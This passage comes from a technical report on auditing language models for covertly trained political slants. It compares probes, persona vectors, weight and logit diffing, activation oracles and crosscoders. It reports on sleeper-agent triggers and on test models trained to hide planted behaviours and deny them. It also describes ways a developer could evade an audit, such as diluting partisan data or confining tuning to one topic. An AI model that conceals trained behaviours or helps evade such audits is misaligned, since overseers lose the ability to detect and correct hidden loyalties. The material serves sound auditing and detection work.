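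A political auditor would similarly need to fine-tune some copies of the reference model on harmless material and others toward known political lines in both directions, then check which group the suspect model resembles. A net shift of 1.3 standard deviations would be alarming if harmless training never produced more than 0.2, but unremarkable if it often produced 1.5. This comparison takes more compute and requires the reference model's full weights.

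### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference of means for a trait that someone can describe in words. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A model receives instructions to show the trait, then instructions to avoid it, and answers the same kinds of questions under both. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula as

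v = mean(h, answers showing the trait) − mean(h, answers not showing it),

where h is the average activation over an answer's tokens at one layer. To see how fine-tuning moved a model along the trait, an auditor takes its average activation on a set of prompts, subtracts the reference model's average and multiplies the result by v, scaled to length 1.

According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. Fine-tuned models that moved further along the vector also showed more of the trait. If this held for a political trait, an auditor could rank several suspect models or releases and decide which to examine first. The correlation wouldn't provide a cutoff for a single model, because it doesn't show how much movement is normal. It was also found for traits that may be easier to isolate than support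 for a party.

Unlike sycophancy, favoring Labour has two possible opposites, neutrality and favoring the Conservatives. A vector built from pro-Labour and neutral answers will partly measure how opinionated an answer is, so a model tuned toward the Conservatives could also score high on it. It is safer to build one vector from pro-Labour and pro-Conservative answers and a second from opinionated and neutral answers.

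The method also needs a model that will produce examples for both sides of the contrast. Zeng and colleagues tried it on 53 traits, none of them political, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any examples for "evil". A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model worked instead. An assistant trained to stay out of politics might refuse too. An auditor could then use partisan texts written by people, as Tam did.

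Decent evidence supports the assumption that fine-tuning works through directions the model already has. Nadaf extracted a small group of "reckless speaker" directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice made 27.7% of its answers broadly misaligned. Removing those directions from the activations throughout the same training cut that share to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. The result comes from one model and isn't about politics, but it suggests that a developer couldn't easily change a model's character broadly while avoiding the directions an auditor would measure.

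### Knowledge mistaken for a stance

The most common mistake is to treat a model's knowledge of an ideology as its own position. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment by Kim and colleagues with a revealing control. The model saw a US politician's name and only had to spell it backward. Nourji also tried members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. The figures are correlations between predicted and true ideology for the best attention head:

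| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a statement by a US politician | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Write a statement by a European politician | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Spell a US politician's name backward | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Spelling a name backward doesn't express an ideology, so the probe is picking up the model's association between the name and a set of views. The age of the data doesn't explain the weaker European results, since US politicians from the same years gave results close to the recent ones. Nourji suggests that the European politicians may appear less often in English training text. A probe for a smaller country's politics would probably need better labels and might still work less well.

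A probe's rating can also change within a single answer, depending on which argument the text is presenting. When Kim and colleagues had Mistral write a balanced essay on immigration, the probe rated the passage on benefits as liberal and the passage on problems as conservative.

Comparing two models' probe scores cancels out the knowledge they share, but the suspect model may have learned more about politics during its latest training. An auditor can check for this with mirrored prompts about left and right. Better knowledge should make conservative subjects score further right and liberal ones further left, while political tuning should move most scores in the same direction. If the probe scores shift but the model's answers to the same questions don't, the auditor has found a change in how the model represents politics, but not one that users would notice.

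### Training that moves the direction itself

Applying a probe fitted on the reference model to the suspect model assumes that the same direction represents the same thing in both. If training has rotated the direction, the probe may show a shift that has little to do with politics, or miss a political one. This is why Tam's scores for the base Llama have no clear partisan meaning.

To check for this, the auditor can run the original labeled texts through the suspect. If the old probe's AUROC is 0.94 in the reference model and 0.93 in the suspect, it still separates the parties and the scores are probably comparable, but they aren't if it has dropped to 0.70. The auditor can also fit a new probe on the suspect and calculate the cosine similarity between the old and new probes' directions. That cosine should be compared with a benchmark rather than with 1, because even in one model, probes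 fitted on different portions of Tam's tweets had cosines of only about 0.90.

Directions in a model's activations can remain effective through later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in OLMo 3 7B's training still changed the finished model's behavior in the expected way. A system prompt may disrupt these directions more than training does. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that telling a model to adopt a liberal or conservative viewpoint reorganizes its representations of common words, with a consistent pattern in the second half of the layers. An auditor should therefore repeat any probe test with the operator's real system prompt in place.

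### Political lines off the left-right axis

A probe detects only the part of a change that lies along its direction, w. If w has length 1 and tuning moves the activations by a distance D at an angle θ to w, the score changes by D cos θ. At 80 degrees, that is about 17% of D. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a left-right probe could barely detect a change along a direction specific to one politician.

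Political positions often don't fit on a single left-right axis. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. Models can also represent left-wing and right-wing concepts similarly. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, one left-wing direction and the direction for authority, which the study counts as right-wing, had a correlation of 0.85. By layer 28, the correlation had fallen to −0.17.

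Tuning a model on one political issue may still shift its stance on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models to the left or right on one topic at a time and identified some neurons that affect political stance in general and others that affect a single topic. A left-right probe has a fair chance of detecting changes in the general neurons. The study also describes a way to freeze the general neurons during training so that a change on one topic spreads less. This method is meant to prevent side effects, but a developer could also use it to confine covert tuning to one topic.

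This failure shows up as a near-zero net shift alongside a clear change in answers on one subject, or as a large difference between the models' activations that doesn't lie along w. Auditors can address it by training a separate probe for each suspected issue, party or politician, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. They can also look for features without choosing labels first.

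### Conditional lines

If the suspect model follows a political line only under a condition that none of the test prompts meet, it may process those prompts almost exactly as the reference model does, and the probe will find nothing. This probably applies to the models that Lamerton and Roger made secretly loyal to one politician.

In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* examined sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The researchers computed a direction in the models' activations from two short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. This direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behavior from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99. This early result made the problem look easier than it is. The test set included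 prompts with the trigger, so the result doesn't show that a probe can expose a sleeper agent whose trigger never appears. The researchers also cautioned that their training method might have made the bad behavior unusually easy to detect. Later work by Goyal and colleagues supports that caution, since their lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

An auditor can improve the odds of detection by examining individual prompts instead of relying on the average. If one prompt in 100 meets the condition and its score moves by 2.0, the average moves by only 0.02, too little to notice. Sorting the prompts by how far their scores moved would put that one at the top. The auditor could then test variations of it to find out what caused the shift.

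A developer could also run the probe on real conversations, because a score takes very little extra computing once the model has processed the text. Some users will meet conditions that no auditor thought to test. However, the developer would need access to private conversations, and detecting loyalty to one politician would still require a probe for that politician.

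## Comparing the suspect model with an earlier copy

A probe for loyalty to one politician helps only an auditor who already suspects the model of favoring that politician. An auditor who has a copy of the model from just before the disputed training can start without a particular politician in mind, by subtracting the earlier copy from the later one and examining the difference. The subtraction mostly cancels out what the two copies share and leaves the effect of the training in between.

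The difference between the suspect model and the earlier copy includes everything that changed in the training between them. It would include a new habit of using bullet points along with any new view on taxation, so the auditor has to interpret the difference as well as measure it. The main comparison methods differ in what the auditor subtracts, and therefore in the access they require.

| Method | What the auditor subtracts | Access needed |
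|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Average activations on random text | Activations of both copies, and the ability to change them |
| Weight decomposition | The weights themselves | Full weights of both copies |
| Logit comparison | Scores for every possible next token | Complete logits from both copies |
| Activation oracles | Activations on the same prompt | Activations of both copies, and the weights of one to train the oracle |

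### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, reads that shift:

1. Take 10,000 random passages of the kind used in pretraining. Run them through both copies and record the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
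2. At each position, subtract the earlier copy's activations from the tuned copy's and average over all the passages: δ = mean(h_tuned − h_earlier).
3. Turn δ into words. One technique, Logit Lens, puts it through the model's last step, which normally converts activations into token scores. Another, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that repeats a series of words, so that the next word the model predicts indicates what δ represents.
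4. Steer the tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests. The multiple should be as large as possible without making the answers incoherent.

Because the passages are random, averaging over them leaves mostly the shift that training added to nearly every text. A probe test that subtracts control prompts would cancel this shift, so running both tests makes sense.

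One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words read from its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into one about cat coffee. This example doesn't show whether a political preference can spread the same way, but if it can, an auditor screening the training data would see only numbers and would need a method like this one to notice the preference.

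Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 test models, built from seven ordinary models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents, which are invented articles and reports that present false facts as true. Six were trained to give bad advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and the last to love cats. GPT-5 acted as the auditor and had to work out what each model had been trained to do.

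| What the AI auditor had | Found the broad subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The two columns correspond to grades of at least 2 and at least 4 out of 5. In a political audit, the lower grade would roughly mean discovering that someone had trained the model on material about abortion, and the higher one discovering which side the material took. One of the false facts concerned abortion in Kansas, but it was a single claim rather than a slant, and the main results include no separate score for it. All 33 models had something to find, so the scores don't measure how often the AI auditor would invent a purpose for a harmless update.

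Auditors of open-weight models often have only the base model for comparison. Minder and colleagues repeated the test against the base model for ten of the models trained on false facts, and the AI auditor did about as well as before. This result is convenient but a little suspicious, because the difference between the two models now included all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

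### Splitting the weight difference

An auditor with both sets of weights can compare them without running any text. When a layer multiplies its incoming activations a by its matrix of weights W, the tuned copy's output differs from the earlier copy's by ΔW · a, where

ΔW = W_tuned − W_earlier.

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simpler matrices, called components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

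Each component responds to one pattern in the incoming activations (v) and pushes the output in one direction (u). The singular value σ sets the strength of the push, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest.

If a layer has only two activations and its ΔW has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), the singular values of ΔW are 0.9 and 0.1. The leading component has 0.45 in every entry, and the weaker one has rows (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.05). An auditor who keeps only the leading component of ΔW discards the weaker one. The table below shows how this affects different inputs.

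| Incoming activations | Full change | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.05, −0.05) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0, 0) | (0.1, −0.1) |

The kept component makes up 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, of the matrix's total squared size. It fully reproduces the change when the two activations are equal, but reproduces none of it when they are opposite, as in the pattern (1, −1). If a political line depended on that pattern, the auditor would have discarded the part of the change that produces it.

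*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies this cut to the models in *AuditBench*, which have planted behaviors and were further trained to deny them. The auditor adds only the leading component of each ΔW to the earlier copy's weights, then asks the resulting model about its quirks. The cut should restore the planted behavior without the denial if the behavior makes up the strongest component and the denial a weaker one, but nobody has confirmed that the components divide this way.

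Results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behavior. An AI investigator read a model's answers to 15 requests for a confession and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on synthetic documents describing the behavior, but only 18% to 38% for models trained on example conversations demonstrating it. This is probably because a model trained on descriptions can describe itself. Even before being trained to deny their behavior, models trained on conversations confessed only 10.5% of the time when asked, compared with 59% for those trained on documents.

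The lower range probably applies to political tuning. A developer who wants a chatbot to favor a party would most naturally train it on example answers or raters' preferences, and has no reason to train it on articles describing its bias toward the party.

The *AuditBench* models are also a favorable case for this method. Each has one planted behavior, and all were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. LoRA limits how many components ΔW can have, and most of the matrices examined had only one or two that mattered. When researchers applied the cut to another model with 52 planted biases, keeping only the leading component revealed none of them, and keeping two revealed three. Keeping a third component revealed no more biases, although the AI investigator then began to suspect what the biases had in common.

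Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the same decomposition to monitor a model in use. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. As the model handles ordinary requests, software records the normal range of alignment between its activations and each direction, then flags any request that falls outside that range. On models that drop their safety rules when a secret phrase appears, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of requests containing the phrase and less than 1% of harmless requests.

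This monitor would help detect a political line that appears only under some condition, because the auditor doesn't need to know the condition or have a probe for the politician. But a user still has to meet the condition while the monitor is running. Performance was less consistent when the training concerned a whole topic. On models that had been made to forget a subject, the monitor detected between 36% and 95% of questions about it, depending on the model. Training a slant on immigration would probably be more like training on a topic than training on a secret phrase.

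Zhong and Raghunathan also examined OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary assistants that anyone can download. The fine-tuning priorities they identified include mathematics, emoji, prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and Chinese ideological content. The ideological content is notable because nobody planted it for a test, but finding it shows only that the subject received attention in training. A developer might have trained the model to promote the material, refuse questions about it or discuss it evenly, and an auditor would have to examine the model's answers to find out which.

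### Comparing logits

An auditor who can't see activations or weights may still be able to get logits from both copies. One use for them is to exaggerate the difference as the model writes, replacing each token's logit with

z_tuned + α(z_tuned − z_earlier).

If a partisan phrase begins 1% of the tuned copy's answers and 0.1% of the earlier copy's, setting α = 2 raises its relative weight by a factor of about 100, so it begins roughly half of the answers. Without this, the auditor might have needed to read hundreds of ordinary answers to notice the phrase. If α is too high, though, the text becomes incoherent.

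*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a related method, adversarial decoding, and reports that it performs as well as the weight cut. Adversarial decoding also works without the earlier copy if the auditor instead uses a reference with a safety prompt. An auditor looking for political tuning might try a reference prompted to be impartial, but this has not been tested.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid writing new text altogether. Their basic method goes as follows:

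1. Take 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and run the first 30 tokens of each through both copies, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, calculate Δ(w) = z_tuned(w) − z_earlier(w) for every token w in the vocabulary.
3. Note the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Count how often each token appears among these 100 across all positions, and list the most frequent.

Vocabularies usually contain at least 100,000 tokens, so a token chosen at random would appear on the list at about 0.1% of positions or fewer. Kocher and colleagues ran the comparison on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. Even in random web text, "chocolate" was among the most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions.

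The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs when they matched the words to them, which made the matching easier. An auditor who sees "iron", "aluminum" and "atomic" will think of chemistry, but probably won't guess that the model tends to quote atomic numbers. Similarly, an auditor who saw a party's name near the top of a list from a politically tuned model would know to investigate how the model treats that party, but not whether it now praises or attacks it.

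The results also depend on the text used. One of the beliefs concerned color words in Spanish answers, and color words ranked at the top only when the team used multilingual passages. An auditor should therefore run the comparison in every major language the product serves. Reversing the subtraction is also useful, because a count of boosted tokens won't directly show that the model has stopped using a word such as "occupation" or "terrorist".

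Auditors can then group tokens that tend to be boosted in the same places. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking and computer code, one group was mostly about baking, another was mostly about coding, and a third consisted almost entirely of words in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. In a political audit, this grouping could help separate party names from harmless changes in style.

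The method requires logits for the whole vocabulary, which commercial interfaces rarely provide. A developer could supply them without handing over any weights, which may make this the easiest of the comparisons to negotiate. Both copies must also split text into the same tokens, as two versions of one model should.

### Asking a model to describe the difference

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. In some, the oracle received activations from a conversation and had to answer questions about the hidden system prompt. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words just before or after those whose activations it received.

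The auditor writes a question with a placeholder token in it and adds the activations, v, at that token:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|,

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. To compare two models, the auditor runs the same prompt through both, sets v = h_tuned − h_earlier and asks the oracle what is happening in the text. Training an oracle took 10 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on an H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one, so cost isn't a serious obstacle.

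Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Half of each model's training data was ordinary chat. The oracle averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as the Activation Difference Lens and slightly better than chat-based auditing. A score of 2 means the AI auditor identified the subject, such as risky finance. Higher scores may have been impossible because most of these models behaved normally outside their subject. The oracle was more practical than the Activation Difference Lens, which needed about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength.

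Oracles can also examine a single model, and the auditor can then ask more specific questions. On 20 models that each hid a secret word, asking directly about the word got the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. To ask a direct question, the auditor needs some idea of what to look for. An auditor could reasonably try "Which party does this model favor?", though the published tests include nothing similar.

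Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty. The formula above makes this worse when comparing models because it divides v by its length, so the oracle receives an equally strong signal whether training changed the model a great deal or hardly at all. An auditor should report the length of v separately, and should also give the oracle differences between pairs of models with no political tuning. If the oracle mentions elections for those pairs too, the same answer about the suspect model is only weak evidence of political tuning.

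### Why narrow test models are easy to read

Most of these results come from models trained on one subject and little else. Minder and colleagues think this makes the models unusually easy to interpret, and they warn against treating them as realistic.

They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push toward cakes improves the model's predictions on all of them, so the model learns to apply that push to every text. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activations along δ with the earlier copy's. This worsened the model's predictions on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in two of the three models tested, as one would expect if the push was useless there.

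They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace significantly. With equal amounts of each, the AI auditor no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5 on any of the three models. With two ordinary passages per document, steering with δ revealed almost nothing. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the trace.

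Part of this effect may be that the models learned less. In the Llama model, the trace dropped to the background level with the smallest amount of added text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of what they had learned. A developer who dilutes political examples with ordinary data may lose some of the intended effect, but perhaps not much.

The most troubling evidence for an auditor is Minder and colleagues' finding that broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, while training a model for a specialist field left a partial one. This also helps explain why their comparison with base models went so well. The narrow training had left a much stronger mark than all the ordinary assistant training combined, which is unlikely in a commercial model.

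Other methods seem to tolerate dilution better. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. That comparison used only one small model, one subject (cake baking), and the weaker Logit Lens version of the Activation Difference Lens. In the models with secret words that Karvonen and colleagues examined, 90% of the training data was ordinary chat, and the oracle still recovered about a fifth of the words.

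### A political line inside an ordinary training run

How well these comparisons would work on a real political line depends heavily on how the developer introduced it. A new owner who quickly retrains a finished model on a few thousand partisan documents would produce a model similar to the narrow test models, and an auditor with the earlier copy would have a good chance of identifying the subject. A company that mixes political examples into its main assistant training would be much harder to catch. If those examples make up 1% of the data, each is diluted by 99 ordinary ones, far more than in any of the mixing experiments.

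Ordinary training can obscure political tuning in the activation difference. Suppose ordinary training shifts the average activations by 10 units, and the political examples shift them by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. The combined shift has a length of √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, and a cosine of only about 0.1 with the political direction. Nearly all the words an auditor read from it would describe the ordinary training. Kocher and colleagues found something similar when they examined a Llama model trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek's R1. Many of the top words, such as "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", reflected the think-aloud style of R1's text.

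Better comparison copies would help the most. An auditor should ask for the last checkpoint before the disputed data and the first one after it. If the political examples were spread throughout the run, the developer or auditor could train another copy on everything except those examples. In the invented example, subtracting that copy would remove the 10 units and leave the 1, provided the two effects add up. Training the copy requires the training data and possibly a lot of computing, and the auditor must already have some idea which examples to leave out.

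Replacing the random web text with political text takes less work. In the test with 52 beliefs, the fiftieth word on the list was among the most boosted at 7.1% of positions. If political passages made up 1% of the text, a word boosted only in those passages would fall far below that rate. The same word could rise to the top if the reference text consisted of speeches, manifestos and news reports from all sides. The method would then depend a little more on prior guesses, but the auditor would have to assume only that the change is political, not which side it favors.

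Once a comparison suggests a particular political line, the auditor can check for it by training the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* used this method to tell models with planted behaviors from controls. The auditor trains 3% to 25% of the model's parameters toward the suspected behavior, which then appears more readily in a model that already had it. The earlier copy would be an ideal control. Training too large a share of the parameters removes the difference between the two models, because both then learn the behavior.

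DeepSeek's R1 and R1 1776, a version that Perplexity retrained to remove the Chinese government's line, would make a good practice pair. Both models' weights are public, and Perplexity announced the retraining's political purpose, so an auditor could check the result against a known answer. The pair would be demanding because of its size, since R1 has 671 billion parameters and the largest model in the experiments above has 70 billion. But the change would be much easier to find than a concealed one, because Perplexity made it in a separate step and declared its subject, and a company hiding a political line would probably do neither.

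## Finding political features with sparse dictionaries

When a company mixes political examples into a larger training run, most differences between two copies of its model have nothing to do with politics. A sparse autoencoder can help separate these differences. It breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction and ideally its own meaning. An auditor can then search the features for political ones without first deciding which party or politician to test for.

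### Breaking activations into features

A list of 4,096 activations is too short to give every concept a number of its own. Models appear to get around this by representing concepts as overlapping directions, which works because only a few concepts matter for any one token. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap by approximating the activations h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on the token. The dictionary contains many more features than there are activations (32 times as many in the main study below), but only about 200 can be active on a typical token. Training adjusts the directions and the formula that computes the strengths to bring the sum as close to h as possible. On the word "Taipei" in a news report, the active features might include one for Taiwan, one for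 capital cities and one for journalistic prose.

The sum never matches h exactly. The dictionary in the main study captured about 82% of the variance in the activations, so a political change in the remaining 18% wouldn't show up in any feature.

Features come without labels, and there are too many to label by hand. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, to label them. For each feature, they collected the ten passages that activated it most, marked the relevant tokens and asked Claude to describe what the passages had in common. They then gave Claude the description and 20 passages, half of them random, and asked it to pick out the ones that matched. A feature counted as interpretable if Claude sorted at least 80% of the passages correctly.

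A label produced this way describes the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's answers. For political features, the two can be very different.

### One dictionary for two models

Separate autoencoders for two models would produce two dictionaries with no obvious correspondence between their entries. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single set of strengths from which it reconstructs both sets of activations:

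h(A) ≈ b(A) + Σ fᵢdᵢ(A)

h(B) ≈ b(B) + Σ fᵢdᵢ(B)

Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, one per model. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

Rᵢ = |dᵢ(A)| / (|dᵢ(A)| + |dᵢ(B)|)

A feature with R near 1 helps reconstruct only model A's activations, one with R near 0 helps only with model B's, and one with R near 0.5 contributes about equally to both. If a feature's directions have lengths of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, R is 0.9. When the models have different numbers of activations per token, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each length by the square root of its model's number.

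Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a million features. The values of R fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model and the rest shared. The researchers couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive features.

R doesn't measure where the two directions point. If training changes how a model treats a party it already knew about, the party's feature could change direction but keep the same length in both copies, leaving R at 0.5. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose two directions had little or negative correlation, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) measures the angle between the directions as well as R, to tell apart shared features that training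 preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected. An auditor looking for political tuning should measure both too, because a developer can make a model favor a party without teaching it a new concept.

### Comparing Qwen with Llama

Earlier crosscoder comparisons between models had focused on a model and its fine-tuned versions. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have no common ancestor. The two models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token for one model and "198" plus "9" for the other. The researchers therefore matched stretches of identical text and used the activations at the last token of each. They collected 100 million matched pairs, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

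They also changed the crosscoder. An ordinary crosscoder favors shared features, because these reduce the reconstruction error for both models. Their version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserved 5% of its 131,072 features for Qwen and 5% for Llama, leaving 90% shared. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model, so its R is exactly 0 or 1. On artificial data where the exclusive concepts were known, this design found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, though usually with more false positives.

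The work required little computing power. Collecting the activations took about a day on three Nvidia H100 chips, and each training run took another day on one chip. Labeling required around 500,000 queries to Claude.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) among Qwen's exclusive features. They tested it by adding multiples of its direction to Qwen's activations, with a strength of 1 equal to the feature's highest activation in the training text. Unsteered Qwen declined to answer when asked about the significance of June 4, 1989. At a strength of −1.5, it described the protests and the army's role in suppressing them. At +2, it said it believed the government had acted to maintain stability and unity.

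Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, unsteered Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature steered at a strength of +0.5, it named the United States as a leader in economic power, innovation, human rights and several other categories.

The researchers then steered each feature on 30 prompts about the relevant country and had Claude rate the answers from 1 to 5 for political alignment. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect when transferred to the other. Each feature's effect was tied to one country, even when the prompts concerned other countries. On those prompts, steering still made Qwen talk about the Communist Party and Llama praise the United States.

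Reducing the CCP feature made Qwen's answers more open, which suggests that the feature helps produce the answers users normally get. However, Anthropic's research summary *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that reducing the American exceptionalism feature in Llama had no notable effect. Llama can therefore make such claims when the feature is amplified, but this isn't evidence that its ordinary answers express the same view.

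The ratings for China also combine refusal and advocacy on one scale. A smooth refusal to discuss Tiananmen scored 3, while active defense of the government scored 4 or 5. An auditor should report the two separately, since a company might have trained a model to avoid a subject without training it to take a side.

Steering was essential because the labels showed little sign of a slant. Claude's label for the CCP feature described text about human rights problems in China and the persecution of dissidents and religious groups. Someone who read only that label might have guessed that Qwen was unusually critical of Beijing. Another label mentioned worries about "debt trap diplomacy" (Chinese loans that leave poorer countries dependent on China), but steering that feature upward made Qwen praise China's overseas infrastructure program.

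This second feature was one of several narrower ones, including features for Taiwan and Hong Kong. The published examples for these features use strengths between 1.5 and 3, higher than the features ever reached in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. At a strength of 3, the Taiwan feature led Qwen to declare itself the only legitimate government of China. Such answers help identify what a feature represents but are poor evidence of what it does in normal use.

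### How much the exclusive features mean

Most of the features exclusive to one model had nothing to do with any meaningful difference in behavior, as Jiralerspong and Bricken stress. The numbers from their main run show how much an auditor would have to sort through:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active at least occasionally | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
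| Flagged by Claude as important | 251 | 351 |
| Political, with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

Most of the flagged features concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and other general safety topics. Many had a close counterpart among the features exclusive to the other model, which suggests that the crosscoder had wrongly split a shared concept into two features.

The flagging instructions given to Claude would also need to change for a political audit. They covered harmful content, including censorship, bias and manipulation, but didn't mention parties, elections or policy. A feature that makes one party's tax plan sound more sensible might not seem harmful enough to flag.

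Jiralerspong and Bricken also began their search expecting to find ideological features, because earlier research had mapped the topics that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss. This doesn't undermine the steering results, but it makes the study weak evidence that an auditor with no suspicions would have picked out the same features. A better example of an unexpected discovery came from a second comparison, in which the researchers found a non-political feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about.

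That comparison also found a CCP feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The researchers count this as a replication, but it isn't independent, because DeepSeek built that model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model. Both models may have inherited the feature from the same pretraining.

An exclusive feature also doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear equivalent in Llama. They checked this by training a separate linear map between the two models, using it to transfer each feature, and comparing the effects of steering. The political features got the top score for exclusivity, but so did a Llama feature for hiking trails and a Qwen feature for leap years and other calendar calculations. Qwen presumably still has a concept of hiking, and Llama could similarly have a political line that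 depends on several features rather than one.

The method also does not show how a feature arose. Anthropic notes that such behavior could come from deliberate training decisions or emerge unintentionally from the data. In a political audit, an exclusive feature is therefore a lead about how the model works, but it does not establish whether anyone tuned the model to have it.

The results vary between training runs. The researchers trained five dedicated crosscoders on Qwen and Llama, setting aside 1% of the features for each model in one run, 3% in another and 5% in the other three. The CCP feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, the Chinese lending feature in three, and the Taiwan and Hong Kong features in two each. A Llama feature for rhetoric that presents Democrats, the media and tech companies as enemies of conservative values appeared only once,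 and steering it had no clear effect. The labels also differed between runs, so deciding whether two runs had found the same feature took some judgment.

One run is therefore not enough to rule out a narrow political line. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a feature, an auditor needs six runs for a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95). This assumes the crosscoder can represent the feature at all. Setting features aside did help, since the one ordinary crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained for comparison found a broad version of the CCP feature, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor might never have looked at it.

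### A model and its own fine-tuned version

*SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, the comparison most important to an audit for covert tuning. But crosscoders can struggle with this comparison, and in preliminary tests Jiralerspong and Bricken's version did too, despite its reserved features.

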